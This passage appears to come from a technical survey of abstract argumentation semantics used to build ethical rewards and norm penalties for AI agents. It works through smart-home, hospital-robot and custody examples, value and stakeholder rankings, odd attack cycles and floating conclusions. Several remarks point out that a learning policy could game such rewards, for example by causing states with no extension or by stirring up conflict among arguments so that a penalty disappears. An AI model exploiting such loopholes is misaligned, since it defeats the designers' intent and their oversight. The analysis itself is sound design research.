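Now suppose that the drug cures one of the patients and kills the other, and the doctor can't tell which is which. X and Y still attack each other and nothing breaks the tie, so the graph is the same. But this case has a right answer, which a blood test would reveal, so it is not a dilemma.

The conflict account suits genuine dilemmas, if there are any, because it treats both obligations as binding. It gives the wrong result when the doctor doesn't know which patient the drug would cure, because it implies an obligation to treat the patient whom the drug would kill. The doctor knows that one of the two obligations holds, which is $O(p) \vee O(q)$. The disjunctive account gives the weaker $O(p \vee q)$, which is true whichever patient the drug would cure. That makes it the better reading of ignorance, but it does not justify picking a patient at random. The sensible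 course may be to give the drug to nobody until the test results arrive, even though a fully informed doctor would certainly not do that.

A designer who wants to treat these cases differently must therefore put more information in the graph. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) does this by giving arguments different types. It calls a case a "moral dilemma" when extensions contain conflicting obligations, and a "normative conflict" when extensions differ on how to classify the situation, for instance on whether a remark counts as blasphemy. If no dilemma remains, the system recommends every obligation that appears in at least one extension. The paper describes this as credulous about obligations and skeptical about classifications and permissions. This approach is close to the division suggested above, except that the system never recommends both sides of a dilemma.

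Both kinds of conflict can arise at once in the smart home. Suppose the sensor readings are ambiguous, so that the argument from medical use (D) and the argument that the use was recreational (E) attack each other. The preferred extensions are then {B, E}, {A, C, E} and {A, C, D}, and the grounded extension is empty. A method for breaking ties should treat the conflict between B and the pair A and C, which is about what matters more, differently from the conflict between D and E, which is about what happened.

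### Ranking the values behind the arguments

Trevor Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) assigns each argument a value that it promotes. An *audience* is a ranking of the values. For a given audience, an attack fails if the attacked argument's value ranks above the attacker's, and succeeds otherwise. The usual semantics then apply to the graph of successful attacks. Factual arguments can share a special value that ranks highest for every audience, so that no audience can dismiss a fact by preferring another value.

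Applying this to the smart home requires one value per argument. Let A (the parents) promote autonomy, B (the law) legality, and C (the manufacturer) privacy. If an audience ranks legality first, the attacks from A and C on B fail. E still defeats D, so B has no remaining attacker. The only extension under all three semantics is then {B, E}, and the home calls the police. If the audience ranks autonomy first, legality second and privacy third, A defeats B. C's attack on B fails, but C is still accepted because B was its only attacker. The extension is {A, C, E}, and the home does not call. Of the six possible rankings, the two that put legality first lead the home to call the police, and the other four lead it not to.

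Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it and *subjectively acceptable* if at least one does. In the smart home example, only E is objectively acceptable, while A, B, C and E are subjectively acceptable. Under preferred semantics without values, exactly the same arguments are accepted skeptically and credulously, respectively. In this case, ranking the values only moves the disagreement from the choice of an extension to the choice of an audience.

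Bench-Capon proves that each audience has a single, non-empty preferred extension as long as every cycle of attacks contains at least two different values. The values in such a cycle must rise in rank at some point, and the attack at that point fails, which breaks the cycle. When the arguments in a cycle all promote the same value, no ranking can break it. X and Y both promote the life of a patient, so every audience is left with the same two extensions. Value rankings therefore do not resolve the symmetrical cases that philosophers most often give as examples of genuine dilemmas.

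The 2019 smart-home proposal by Liao and colleagues first computes the preferred extensions without considering values, and only then uses the ranking to compare the sets of values that the extensions serve. {B, E} serves health and legality. {A, C, E} serves health, responsibility, autonomy, privacy and the good of customers. The ranking, from highest to lowest, is legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of customers, health.

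To compare two sets of values, the program also needs a principle for turning a ranking of single values into a ranking of sets. Liao and colleagues consider two:

- Under the *democratic* principle, set $V_1$ is at least as good as $V_2$ if every value in $V_2$ is matched or outranked by some value in $V_1$.
- Under the *elitist* principle, $V_1$ is at least as good as $V_2$ if some value in $V_2$ is matched or outranked by every value in $V_1$.

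When the ranking is complete, as here, the democratic principle reduces to comparing the highest value in each set, and the elitist principle to comparing the lowest. The highest values are legality and responsibility, so the democratic principle selects {B, E} and the home calls the police. The lowest value is health in both sets, so the elitist principle leaves a tie. Liao and colleagues report both results.

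Six values can be ranked strictly in 720 ways, and counting the outcomes shows how much depends on the principle:

| Principle | Rankings that favour calling | Rankings that oppose calling | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 120 | 480 | 120 |
| Elitist | 480 | 120 | 120 |

The democratic result depends only on which value ranks first. The side against calling the police has four values that the other side lacks, so it has four chances of holding the top value, while the side for calling has one, legality. The elitist result depends only on which value ranks last, so each of those four values is a way for the side against calling to lose. The elitist principle can therefore penalize a position for gaining support. Suppose the good of customers ranks last and health second to last. Without the manufacturer's argument, the two extensions tie because health is the lowest value in each.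 That argument opposes calling the police, but adding it gives the side against calling the lowest-ranked value, so the elitist principle favors calling.

A more serious problem arises when the facts are also uncertain. In the version with ambiguous sensors, the democratic principle with legality ranked first selects {B, E} from the three preferred extensions. The home then accepts E, that the use was recreational, only because E belongs to the extension that serves legality, so a ranking of values has settled a question of fact. Bench-Capon's method avoids this. With legality first, it removes the attacks from A and C on B but leaves D and E attacking each other, which gives the extensions {B, E} and {A, C, D}. The home should call the police if the use was recreational and should not if it was medical, but it still has to find out which it was.

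Both methods need someone to supply the ranking. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to provide it before a system goes on sale, but would let users set it for systems that can do little harm. They also concede that people may need another layer of argument to settle the ranking, and that a stakeholder who submits norms after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage.

### Ranking the stakeholders

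*The Jiminy Advisor* uses a ranking only as a last resort. It works with norms, such as "devices that collect user data should protect the privacy of their users", and builds arguments from them. The procedure has four levels, and at each one the program checks whether the extensions still contain conflicting obligations:

1. Each stakeholder's arguments are evaluated separately.
2. The program puts everyone's arguments in one graph.
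3. It pools the norms themselves, so that a new argument can combine norms from different stakeholders.
4. It applies special norms that say which stakeholder takes priority in which circumstances, and removes or reverses attacks accordingly.

Liao and colleagues test this by hand on the case of a smart speaker in Norway that has recorded evidence of a serious threat to society. At the first level, the law requires the device to comply with it, the user wants the device to protect privacy, and the manufacturer wants the device to collect data without permission. Each obligation conflicts with the other two. The user also has a norm in favour of reporting threats, but the user's own privacy argument defeats it.

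At the second level there are two preferred extensions. In one the speaker collects data and reports the threat, and in the other it protects privacy. The argument for legal compliance drops out because the manufacturer's argument defeats it and it does not attack back. At the third level the number of preferred extensions rises to three. The manufacturer's norm that a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there combines with a legal norm that such businesses must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the resulting argument attacks the manufacturer's own argument for collecting data. Pooling norms can also reduce the number of extensions. When Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a legal permission not to protect privacy, the third level has a single extension.

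The fourth level settles the original case. One norm gives the law priority over the manufacturer when a device collects data, and another gives the law priority over the user when there is a threat. Under the only remaining extension, the speaker should comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat. If there is no threat, a third norm gives the user priority over the law, and the privacy argument defeats the argument for legal compliance. So the same two arguments can have opposite outcomes depending on the circumstances. This partly answers the objection that a fixed ranking makes one consideration more important than another in every case. The program also checks the grounds for each priority separately, so no stakeholder can gain priority merely by asserting a disputed description of the situation.

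When the program compares arguments with several contributors, it uses only the stakeholders that the two arguments do not share. The GDPR argument draws on the law and the manufacturer, and the argument for collecting data draws on the manufacturer alone. Because both arguments share the manufacturer, it is excluded, which leaves the law with no stakeholder to outrank. Oddly, under the definition as written, the GDPR argument therefore wins even if the manufacturer has priority over the law.

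Liao and colleagues choose preferred semantics for the example because grounded semantics often leads to empty recommendations and stable extensions may not exist. The choice also matters because they count a dilemma as resolved at a level if the extensions there contain no conflicting obligations. From the second level on, grounded semantics gives a single extension, and Liao and colleagues prove that the obligations in one extension never conflict. So under grounded semantics every dilemma counts as resolved by the second level, even when the recommendation contains no obligations, as in the smart-speaker case.

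A dilemma can also remain after all four levels. The program might then let the agent choose freely, or pass on the obligations from a largest group of extensions that do not conflict with one another. Liao and colleagues say the right choice may depend on the agent and the situation. For a self-driving car, they suggest going through as many levels as time allows, while for sensitive applications the stakeholders might prefer to stop at the first level that leaves no dilemma, so that the program favours one stakeholder only if it has to.

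The stakeholder ranking that Alcaraz uses to break mutual attacks is simpler. In the smart home, ranking the law above the family and the manufacturer gives the grounded extension {B, E}. Ranking the family first, the law second and the manufacturer third gives {A, C, E}, because the parents' argument defeats the legal one and so reinstates the manufacturer's. If the family and the law rank equally, both above the manufacturer, A and B still attack each other and the result is {E}. The norm then remains undecided, so the home, like the taxi, is not penalized for ignoring it.

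The two systems treat joint arguments differently. For Alcaraz, an argument is as strong as its highest-ranked backer, so a low-ranked stakeholder can win by getting a high-ranked one to endorse its argument. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, one argument is stronger than another only if, leaving out the contributors they share, all of its contributors outrank all of the other's. The same ranking and arguments could therefore lead to different decisions in the two systems.

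All these methods assume that one side has the stronger claim, or at least that someone has the authority to say so. In a genuine dilemma, the ranking produces a decision but does not cancel the obligation that the agent breaks. The graph no longer records that obligation once the program has deleted the attack.

### Forbidden options and permitted ones

Mutual attack between two options can also mean either that each makes the other wrong, or that both are permissible but the agent can pick only one. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases using the philosopher Chris Tucker's theory of reasons, which gives each reason two weights. Its *justifying* weight pushes an option towards being permissible, and its *requiring* weight pushes the alternatives towards being impermissible. A wish to avoid burns can justify staying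 out of a burning building, but it doesn't require anyone to stay out.

Yu and colleagues treat each option as an argument. Let $J(a,b)$ and $R(a,b)$ be the total justifying and requiring weight for option $a$ when it is compared with $b$. Then

$$a \text{ attacks } b \quad \text{if and only if} \quad R(a,b) > J(b,a)$$

An option is permissible if no other option attacks it. In a dilemma, two options attack each other and neither is permissible. When two options are unattacked, both are permissible and the agent is merely undecided.

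Dilemmas cannot arise if every reason justifies at least as much as it requires. If $a$ and $b$ attacked each other, then $R(a,b) > J(b,a) \ge R(b,a) > J(a,b) \ge R(a,b)$, which is impossible. If every reason requires more than it justifies, at least one option in each pair attacks the other. On this theory, then, whether there are moral dilemmas depends on whether some moral reasons require more than they justify.

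In Tucker's main example, a child is trapped in a burning building. The agent can save the child and suffer severe burns, keep a promise to meet a friend at a café, or stand by. Given the weights, going to the café attacks standing by, and there are no other attacks. Saving the child and going to the café are both permissible, because avoiding the burns provides a large justifying weight.

An agent must still choose one option. Yu and colleagues therefore extend the graph by adding mutual attacks between any two options where neither attacked the other. Options that were in a real dilemma also attack themselves, which keeps them out of every extension. Yu and colleagues prove that an option is permissible exactly when it belongs to some preferred extension of the extended graph. Here credulous acceptance means "permitted", whereas on van Fraassen's account it means "obligatory". A designer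 who rewards credulously accepted arguments needs to know which meaning applies to the graph.

To choose among permissible options, they prefer the one that is more strongly permitted. Option $a$ is at least as good as $b$ if

$$J(a,b) - R(b,a) \ge J(b,a) - R(a,b)$$

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who must award custody of a child to one parent. The child's bond with the father has justifying weight 7 and requiring weight 3, and the better schools near the mother have weights 6 and 2. Both awards are permissible, since 7 is at least 2 and 6 is at least 3. The father's margin is 7 − 2 = 5 and the mother's is 6 − 3 = 3, so the father gets custody. They describe the numbers as illustrative. The decision depends on them, since raising the justifying weight of the schools from 6 to 9 would give custody to the mother.

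The tie-break has a flaw that does not show up in the custody case. Moving the requiring weights to the other side of the inequality gives $J(a,b) + R(a,b) \ge J(b,a) + R(b,a)$. The rule therefore adds each option's justifying and requiring weights, which discards the distinction between them on which the theory rests. In the fire example, going to the café has a justifying weight of 525 and a requiring weight of 25 when compared with saving the child, and saving the child has 100 of each. The totals are 550 and 200, so the rule prefers the café. The agent's wish to avoid burns was supposed to excuse not saving the child, but the tie-break counts it as a reason to prefer that option. A learner rewarded for the preferred option would be trained to go to the café.

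## Formal results on odd attack cycles

When two arguments attack each other, each defends itself against the other. In a ring of three, where each argument attacks only the next, an argument can be defended only by the one it attacks, so no argument can be defended without contradiction.

Suppose a hospital robot has time for one task. One patient has fallen, another is waiting for water that the robot promised to bring, and a nurse has told the robot to fetch linen. That gives three arguments:

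- **H**: help the patient who has fallen.
- **P**: keep the promise to bring water.
- **I**: follow the instruction to fetch linen.

The hospital also has three priority rules, each sensible by itself. An emergency excuses keeping a promise late, so H attacks P. Routine instructions do not cancel promises to patients, so P attacks I. A robot that has other work from the staff must leave fallen patients to the staff, so I attacks H. Nobody noticed that the three attacks form a cycle.

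### Rings of three, four and one

The ring has no unattacked argument, so the grounded extension is empty.

The only preferred extension is the empty set, because no admissible set contains H, P or I. I attacks H, and only P attacks I, so a set that contains H must also contain P to defend it. But H attacks P, so that set is not conflict-free. The same reasoning rules out P and I.

A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. The conflict-free sets here are ∅, {H}, {P} and {I}. The empty set attacks nothing, {H} attacks P but not I, {P} attacks I but not H, and {I} attacks H but not P, so there is no stable extension.

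Unlike an odd ring, a ring of four arguments has stable extensions. If *a* attacks *b*, *b* attacks *c*, *c* attacks *d* and *d* attacks *a*, then {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*} are both preferred and stable. The set {*a*, *c*} is conflict-free, and it defends both its members because *c* attacks *d*, which attacks *a*, and *a* attacks *b*, which attacks *c*. The same reasoning applies to {*b*, *d*}. The grounded extension is still empty. Accepting one argument in a ring means rejecting the next and accepting the one after that. This alternation is consistent in an even ring, but in an odd ring it leads to rejecting the argument that was accepted at the start.

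A self-attacking argument is an attack cycle of length one. Suppose a patient tells the robot, "Ignore everything I tell you." Argument T concludes that the robot should disregard the patient's instructions, because the patient said so. T undermines its own basis, so it attacks itself. The same patient has asked for privacy, which supports the norm N, "do not enter this room", and T attacks N as well. The only preferred extension is again empty, and there is no stable extension. T can never be accepted, but its attack still prevents N from being accepted. In Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO, the stakeholder ranking only resolves mutual attacks, so N remains undecided and the penalty rule allows the robot to enter the room without a penalty.

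### Losing the unrelated verdicts

The graph can be extended with an argument L, "do not disclose patients' records, because the law forbids it", which neither attacks nor is attacked by any argument. Grounded and preferred semantics both return {L}, so the conflict over the robot's tasks does not affect the verdict on records. Stable semantics still has no extension, because a stable extension would also have to contain or attack each of H, P and I. Under stable semantics, one odd cycle therefore removes every verdict in the graph. In an example in *pygarg*, Mailly's Python library for evaluating attack graphs, a single self-attacking argument leaves a graph with no stable extension, even though the graph's two preferred extensions agree on two arguments.

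Under the convention that every argument is skeptically accepted when no extension exists, H, P, I and L are all skeptically accepted, even though none of them is credulously accepted.

In the solver competition that Gaggl and colleagues describe, a program earned one point for an answer that followed this convention and lost five for an answer that did not. A reward program that calls such a solver would inherit the convention.

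In the version of the smart home example where the legal argument overrides the other two, the only stable extension is {B, E}, and the simple formula gives a reward of 1 for calling the police. Adding an unrelated argument that attacks itself removes that extension. Skeptical acceptance then counts every argument, one for calling and two against, so the reward drops to 1/3, as if the graph contained no attacks. Under credulous acceptance, no argument counts, so the reward is the neutral value, 1/2.

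When there are no extensions, vacuous skeptical acceptance also changes norm penalties. If the program penalizes violations of accepted norms, every norm becomes binding, even those with an undisputed exception. If it instead penalizes non-compliance unless an excuse is accepted, all non-compliance is excused. Scoring each extension separately does not help, because there are no scores to take the minimum of, and the mean is zero divided by zero.

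Baroni and colleagues avoid the paradox by defining skeptical and credulous acceptance only when an extension exists. They also propose a finer status that lists every label an argument receives across the extensions. For example, each argument in a ring of four has the status {in, out} under stable semantics. If a graph has no stable extension, each argument's status is the empty set, which a program can distinguish from {undecided}. The empty set still gives the learner no numerical reward, so the program could stop the run, skip the update, or use another semantics for that step.

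### What cycles guarantee

For finite graphs, the parity of the cycles determines how many extensions are possible:

| Cycles in the graph | Preferred extensions | Stable extensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | exactly one | the same one |
| Even only | one or more | the same ones |
| Odd only | exactly one | one or none |
| Both | one or more | any number, including none |

Dung proved that without odd cycles every preferred extension is stable. Suppose a preferred extension E leaves some arguments undecided. Each of them has an undecided attacker, as shown in the background section. Following these attackers backwards eventually leads to a group of undecided arguments that can all reach one another through attacks, and that no undecided argument outside the group attacks. If this group had no odd cycle, it could be split into two parts, with every attack within the group going from one part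 to the other. Adding either part to E would give a larger admissible set, which is impossible because E is preferred. So the group must contain an odd cycle.

Without even cycles, there is only one preferred extension. Suppose there were two, $E_1$ and $E_2$. They must conflict, since otherwise their union would be a larger admissible set. Say a member of $E_1$ attacks a member of $E_2$. Then $E_2$ must attack that attacker, $E_1$ must attack back, and so on. In a finite graph, this chain eventually repeats an argument. The repeated argument can't belong to both extensions, because one of them would then contain both it and its attacker. The chain therefore returns to it after an even number of steps, which forms an even cycle and contradicts the assumption.

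An odd cycle does not always prevent a stable extension. If a relative confirms that the patient was joking, this gives an unattacked argument J that attacks T. The only stable extension is then {J, N}, although T still attacks itself. In *On Stable Labellings and Odd-Length Cycles in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Schulz traces the absence of a stable extension to odd cycles in groups like the one in the proof above. In one of Schulz's examples, a ring of three arguments attacks a second ring of three. Deleting one of the first ring's attacks is enough to let every argument in both rings be either accepted or rejected.

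### Dilemmas or paradoxes

Researchers disagree about whether to treat odd and even cycles differently. In *Dilemmas and paradoxes*, Bench-Capon (2016) defends doing so on the grounds that an even cycle is a dilemma, with two coherent positions to choose from, while an odd cycle is a paradox like "this sentence is false", where assuming that a claim is true implies that it is false.

The paper illustrates this with people who accuse each other of speaking falsely. If John and Mary accuse each other, a listener can believe either one. In a ring of three, Mary contradicts John, John contradicts Robin, and Robin contradicts Mary. A listener who believes Mary must reject John, and then has no credible objection to Robin, who contradicts Mary. With two men and two women alternating in a ring, the listener can believe either the men or the women. With five people, as with three, nobody is credible.

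The disagreement is clearest for arguments outside the ring. Suppose John says that he was born in Colchester, and Lesley, who is outside the ring, says he was not. Someone in the ring undermines John's word. If the ring is odd, preferred semantics accepts Lesley's claim in every extension. If it is even, one can believe the group that includes John, so Lesley's claim is only credulously accepted. Bench-Capon considers this correct because an odd ring discredits everyone in it, while an even ring leaves half of them believable.

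Baroni and Giacomin called such results counterintuitive in *Solving semantic problems with odd-length cycles in argumentation* (2003). Their later paper *A Recursive Approach to Argumentation* uses a graph with the same structure as the Lesley case. Witnesses question one another's reliability in a ring, and one side of a separate conflict relies on a witness's word. Baroni and Giacomin think the number of witnesses should not affect the other side. *The Equational Approach to CF2 Semantics* (2012) quotes a related paper by Baroni and colleagues: "Symmetry reasons suggest that all cycles should be treated equally".

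Which side is right seems to depend on what an attack means. If each speaker claims only that the next speaker's statement is false, an odd ring has no consistent assignment of true and false, while an even ring has two. That supports Bench-Capon. But if each witness says only that the next is unreliable, an unreliable accuser may still be right. In a ring of three, all the witnesses could be unreliable without paradox, and we just wouldn't know whom to trust. Treating odd and even rings alike then looks more sensible.

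The hospital robot fits neither description well. There is no hidden fact to discover, and the robot must act, as in a dilemma. But whichever duty it chooses, another overrides it, and no accepted argument answers the objection. In an even ring, either choice answers every objection. This difference is some reason to treat the odd ring as a defect in the priority rules.

Bench-Capon concedes that these intuitions come mainly from law, where a court must decide for one party, and he presents his case as persuasion rather than proof. He also doubts that plausible arguments often form odd cycles, because arguments in real conflicts tend to attack each other. The robot's duties do conflict in both directions, since it has time for only one, and they form a ring only because each priority rule removed one direction of attack. If the hospital dropped the priority of I over H, those two would attack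 each other, and {H} would be the only preferred extension and also stable. Dropping a different rule would change which duty is accepted.

### Repairs and their costs

Dung noted in 1995 that one could argue for accepting an argument whose only attacker defeats itself, and left the problem open. Researchers have since proposed several semantics that handle odd cycles differently.

**Semi-stable semantics** makes the smallest change. The *range* of a set consists of its members and everything they attack. A semi-stable extension is a complete extension whose range cannot be enlarged. At least one always exists, and whenever stable extensions exist, the semi-stable ones are the same. This makes it a natural fallback for a reward program, because it changes the reward only where stable semantics gives no answer. It returns {L} for the ring with L, but T still prevents N from being accepted.

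One drawback of semi-stable semantics is that a paradox can decide an unrelated dilemma. Baroni and colleagues give a graph that can be read as combining the doctor's choice between two patients with the robot's ring. X and Y attack each other, and Y also attacks H, perhaps because the second patient is the one who fell. The preferred extensions are {X} and {Y, P}, but only {Y, P} is semi-stable, because it also determines whether each argument in the ring is accepted or rejected. The doctor would therefore treat the second patient because that choice resolves the conflict in the robot's schedule. Stable semantics has the same flaw. Semi-stable semantics also needs more computation, since credulous acceptance becomes $\Sigma_2^p$-complete instead of NP-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

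**Stage semantics** also selects sets with the largest range, but requires only that they be conflict-free. The ring then has three extensions, {H}, {P} and {I}, and the graph of T and N has one, {N}. But stage semantics can reject an argument that nothing attacks. Suppose *a* attacks *b*, *b* attacks *c*, and *c* attacks itself. Both {*a*} and {*b*} are stage extensions, so a judge that uses credulous acceptance could reward an act because of *b*, even though *a* refutes it. Stage semantics has the same complexity as semi-stable semantics.

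**CF2** was Baroni and Giacomin's own proposal. It works through the graph in order:

1. Divide the graph into components, where two arguments share a component if each can reach the other through attacks.
2. In every component that no other component attacks, choose a largest conflict-free subset, meaning one that cannot be enlarged.
3. Delete the arguments in later components that the chosen ones attack, and repeat the procedure on what remains.

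The ring H, P, I is a single component. Its largest conflict-free subsets are {H}, {P} and {I}, so these are its CF2 extensions. All three duties are credulously accepted and none is skeptically accepted. The result would be the same if all three attacked one another.

In the graph of T and N, each argument is its own component. T's component comes first, but T attacks itself, so the only conflict-free choice there is the empty set. Nothing chosen attacks N, so the only extension is {N}, and the robot is now penalized for entering the room.

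CF2 does not require an extension to defend its members, so {H} is an extension even though I attacks H and nothing in {H} attacks I. In a ring of six arguments, preferred semantics gives two extensions, both of which counter every attack. CF2 adds three that do not, each made up of two arguments from opposite sides of the ring. A designer who averages the scores would then do so over five extensions instead of two. CF2 still always accepts everything in the grounded extension, so it never rejects an unattacked argument, as stage semantics can.

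*Revisiting the Foundations of Abstract Argumentation* (Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht, 2020) introduces **weak admissibility**, which is based on the idea that a set of arguments should have to be defended only against attackers that could themselves be accepted. The test for a set E starts by deleting E and everything it attacks from the graph. E is weakly admissible if it is conflict-free and none of its attackers belongs to a weakly admissible set of the remaining graph. The definition is recursive, but the test ends because the remaining graph shrinks at each step.

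For {N}, the remaining graph contains only T, which attacks itself and so belongs to no weakly admissible set. N therefore needs no defence against T. For {H}, deleting H and P leaves I with no attackers. I is acceptable in that graph and attacks H, so {H} is not weakly admissible. The ring's members stay unaccepted, as on Bench-Capon's reading, but they no longer prevent arguments outside the ring from being accepted.

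The repairs differ most when a ring attacks a norm. Suppose the linen is in the private room, so that I also attacks N. The table gives the extensions for this case and the two earlier ones, using the largest weakly admissible sets in the last row:

| Semantics | Ring with unrelated L | T attacks itself and N | Ring, with I attacking N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, preferred, semi-stable | {L} | ∅ | ∅ |
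| Stable | no extension | no extension | no extension |
| Stage, CF2 | {H, L}, {P, L}, {I, L} | {N} | {H, N}, {P, N}, {I} |
| Weakly preferred | {L} | {N} | {N} |

In the last column, N is undecided under preferred semantics, credulously but not skeptically accepted under CF2, and skeptically accepted under the weak version. If the reward is based on skeptical acceptance, the robot is penalized for entering the room only under the weak version.

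Dvořák, Ulbricht and Woltran show in *Recursion in Abstract Argumentation is Hard* that all non-trivial standard decision problems for weak admissibility are PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. The good behaviour of weak admissibility also depends on treating arguments as points in a graph with no internal structure. *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) studies arguments built from assumptions that can support one another. In that setting, a self-attacking assumption that has to be accepted can make even the empty set unacceptable.

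Rescuing N also faces a moral objection, because both T and N rest on the patient's word and T is a reason to doubt it. Bench-Capon finds it odd to accept a statement from John merely because John's claim that he always speaks falsely defeats itself. The objection has less force when the self-attacker and its target have different sources. Someone might argue that robots should follow no general rules, which is itself a general rule, and use this to attack a legal ban on entering rooms. Dismissing that argument and keeping the ban seems right. But this case has the same attack graph as the patient's, so a semantics that uses only the attacks must treat the two alike. The designer would have to add the missing information, for instance as a separate argument that the patient is confused.

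In the more recent *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026) object that most semantics require one position to answer all serious objections at once, even if the objections contradict each other. In their example, Miss Scarlett denies having been at the scene of a crime. One witness says she left the library by the west exit, and another says she left by the east exit at the same time. She can rebut either witness, but the two rebuttals are incompatible. Andrews and colleagues instead require the opponent to be consistent, so they accept her denial because no consistent opponent could make both accusations.

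Andrews and colleagues define this through a game in which the two sides take turns adding arguments, and each side's position must stay conflict-free. In the robot case, the opponent of N plays I and the proponent answers with P. The opponent now needs H to attack P, but cannot add it because I attacks H, so N survives. H does not survive, because its proponent cannot answer I without adding P, which H attacks. T can't be played. Deciding whether the proponent can always win is PSPACE-complete. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that the game is still asymmetric, because the opponent never has to defend the arguments it uses.

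### A missing extension as an error report

A defender of stable semantics can say that the hospital's rules contain a mistake, and that a reward program should not hide it by resolving the ring, whether it returns {L} or offers a choice between {H}, {P} and {I}.

Sometimes the correct answer is that no extension exists. Suppose three students have one room for two. Ana prefers Ben to Carl, Ben prefers Carl to Ana, Carl prefers Ana to Ben, and all of them would rather share than live alone. Whichever pair moves in, one of them and the student left out would both prefer to share with each other. If each possible pair is an argument, and one pair attacks another when the student in both prefers the first, the attacks form a cycle of three. This cycle has no stable extension, just as the students have no stable arrangement.

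Bench-Capon, who defends preferred rather than stable semantics, likewise regards a new semantics as a last resort and would first check how the arguments were represented. Schulz's method helps with that check by identifying the cycles that must change. One change may be enough, but in the worst case every odd cycle needs one. The method doesn't determine which attack to change. Deleting the attack of I on H gives the stable extension {H, I}, which accepts two tasks when the robot has time for only one. Reversing the attack gives {H}. That choice is a moral judgment about whether the nurse's instruction should outweigh the fallen patient.

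The error report is harder to use in training because different arguments are active in different states, so a graph may have a stable extension in most states and lack one in a few. If J is active only when a relative is present, T prevents a stable extension only when the relative is absent. A designer can do part of the check in advance by searching the full graph for odd cycles. If there are none, every state has a stable extension, because deactivating arguments never creates a cycle. A program can do this search quickly, whereas deciding whether a given graph has a stable extension is NP-complete.

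If odd cycles remain, the program may during training reach a state with no extension, and a policy might learn to cause such states. The missing extension is useful as a warning only if the program stops or records the state so that somebody can correct the graph. If it substitutes the neutral value and continues, a robot that discloses patients' records in that state gets the same reward as one that keeps them private.

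## Formal results on floating conclusions

Extensions can contain different moral arguments and still support the same conclusion about what a machine should do. A *floating conclusion* is a claim supported in every extension, but by different arguments in different extensions.

The smart home example contains such a claim. In one preferred extension, {B, E}, the home should tell the police, and in the other, {A, C, E}, it should tell only the parents. Police officers and parents are responsible adults, so both extensions imply that the home should tell a responsible adult. The first extension supports this claim through B and the second through A, but no argument for it is in both.

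### Common arguments and common conclusions

Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, describes two ways to be skeptical when there are several extensions $E_1, \dots, E_n$. Let $\text{Concl}(S)$ be the set of claims that the arguments in $S$ support. *Argument-level skepticism* intersects the extensions and then collects the conclusions of the arguments that remain:

$$\text{Concl}(E_1 \cap \dots \cap E_n)$$

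*Conclusion-level skepticism* collects the conclusions of each extension first, and then intersects those:

$$\text{Concl}(E_1) \cap \dots \cap \text{Concl}(E_n)$$

The second set always contains the first, because an argument in every extension supports its conclusion in every extension. The floating conclusions are the claims in the second set but not the first.

In the smart home, intersecting the arguments leaves {E}, which supports only the claim that the use was recreational. Intersecting the conclusions keeps that claim and adds the claim that the home should tell a responsible adult. Suppose the program treats this second claim as a norm and gives a penalty of −1 for breaking an accepted norm. If the home tells nobody, the reward is 0 when the arguments are intersected and −1 when the conclusions are intersected. The home can avoid the penalty by telling either the parents or the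 police, which matches the disjunctive account of obligation. Scoring each extension separately also penalizes silence, which scores −1 in both.

*Relevance in Structured Argumentation* (2018) calls a claim a "skeptical" consequence in the first case and a "weakly skeptical" one in the second. Recent systems still use argument-level rules. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which proposes a language for AI agents that do science, counts a claim as justified if at least one complete argument for it is accepted, and as contested if none is accepted but some are undecided. With A and B undecided, the claim about a responsible adult would be contested. A claim with no complete argument is a "gap", whereas AJAR gives contested claims and gaps the same neutral value.

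Whether a claim floats can depend on how finely the designer divides the arguments. In the original case from Liao and colleagues, "alert the parents" is only a step inside A, and B's conclusion does not contradict it. If the designer makes that step a separate argument, nothing attacks it, so it is accepted even under grounded semantics, and the home has to tell the parents regardless of what it does about the police. The claim floats only if the law also rules out that step, for instance by forbidding the home to warn the family before the police arrive. The rest of this section assumes that it does.

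### The four-argument graph

A designer can also write the floating claim as an argument of its own. This takes four arguments:

- **a** (parents): tell the parents and not the police.
- **b** (law): tell the police and not the parents.
- **c**: the home need not tell anybody.
- **d**: the home should tell a responsible adult.

Arguments a and b attack each other. Both also attack c, because each requires the home to tell someone. Argument c attacks d. Young calls this pattern "floating reinstatement".

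Every argument in the graph has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. The preferred extensions are {a, d} and {b, d}, which are also stable. Argument d is in both, so it is skeptically accepted under preferred semantics, although a defends it by defeating c in the first extension and b does so in the second.

The same construction works for any claim. The designer adds an argument c that every argument for the claim attacks, and an argument d that only c attacks. Then d is in every preferred extension exactly when every preferred extension contains an argument for the claim. An ordinary solver for skeptical acceptance can therefore find floating conclusions. But argument-level skepticism can also give different rewards for the same dispute, because the norm affects the reward if the designer has written it as d, but not if it is only the shared conclusion of two arguments.

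*Ideal semantics*, which Dung, Mancarella and Toni proposed in 2007, is a compromise between grounded and preferred semantics. *pygarg* defines the ideal extension as the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension. There is always exactly one, and it can contain more arguments than the grounded extension. For example, if x and y attack each other and y also attacks itself, the grounded extension is empty, but {x} is the only preferred extension and also the ideal one.

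In the four-argument graph, d is the only argument in every preferred extension. The set {d} is not admissible, because c attacks d and d does not attack c. Ideal semantics takes the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension, which here is the empty set, so it also omits d. Argument a defends d in one extension and b defends it in the other, but neither a nor b is in both.

| Rule | Accepted arguments | Reward for telling nobody |
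|---|---|---|
| Grounded | none | 0 |
| Ideal | none | 0 |
| Preferred or stable, skeptical | d | −1 |
| Preferred or stable, credulous | a, b, d | −1 |

If b is inactive, a has no attacker and defeats c, so all the rules accept d and the home gets −1 for telling nobody. Activating b adds a second reason against silence, but removes the penalty under grounded and ideal semantics. This gives a learner an incentive to create conflict between the arguments that defend a norm.

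### The objection to directly skeptical methods

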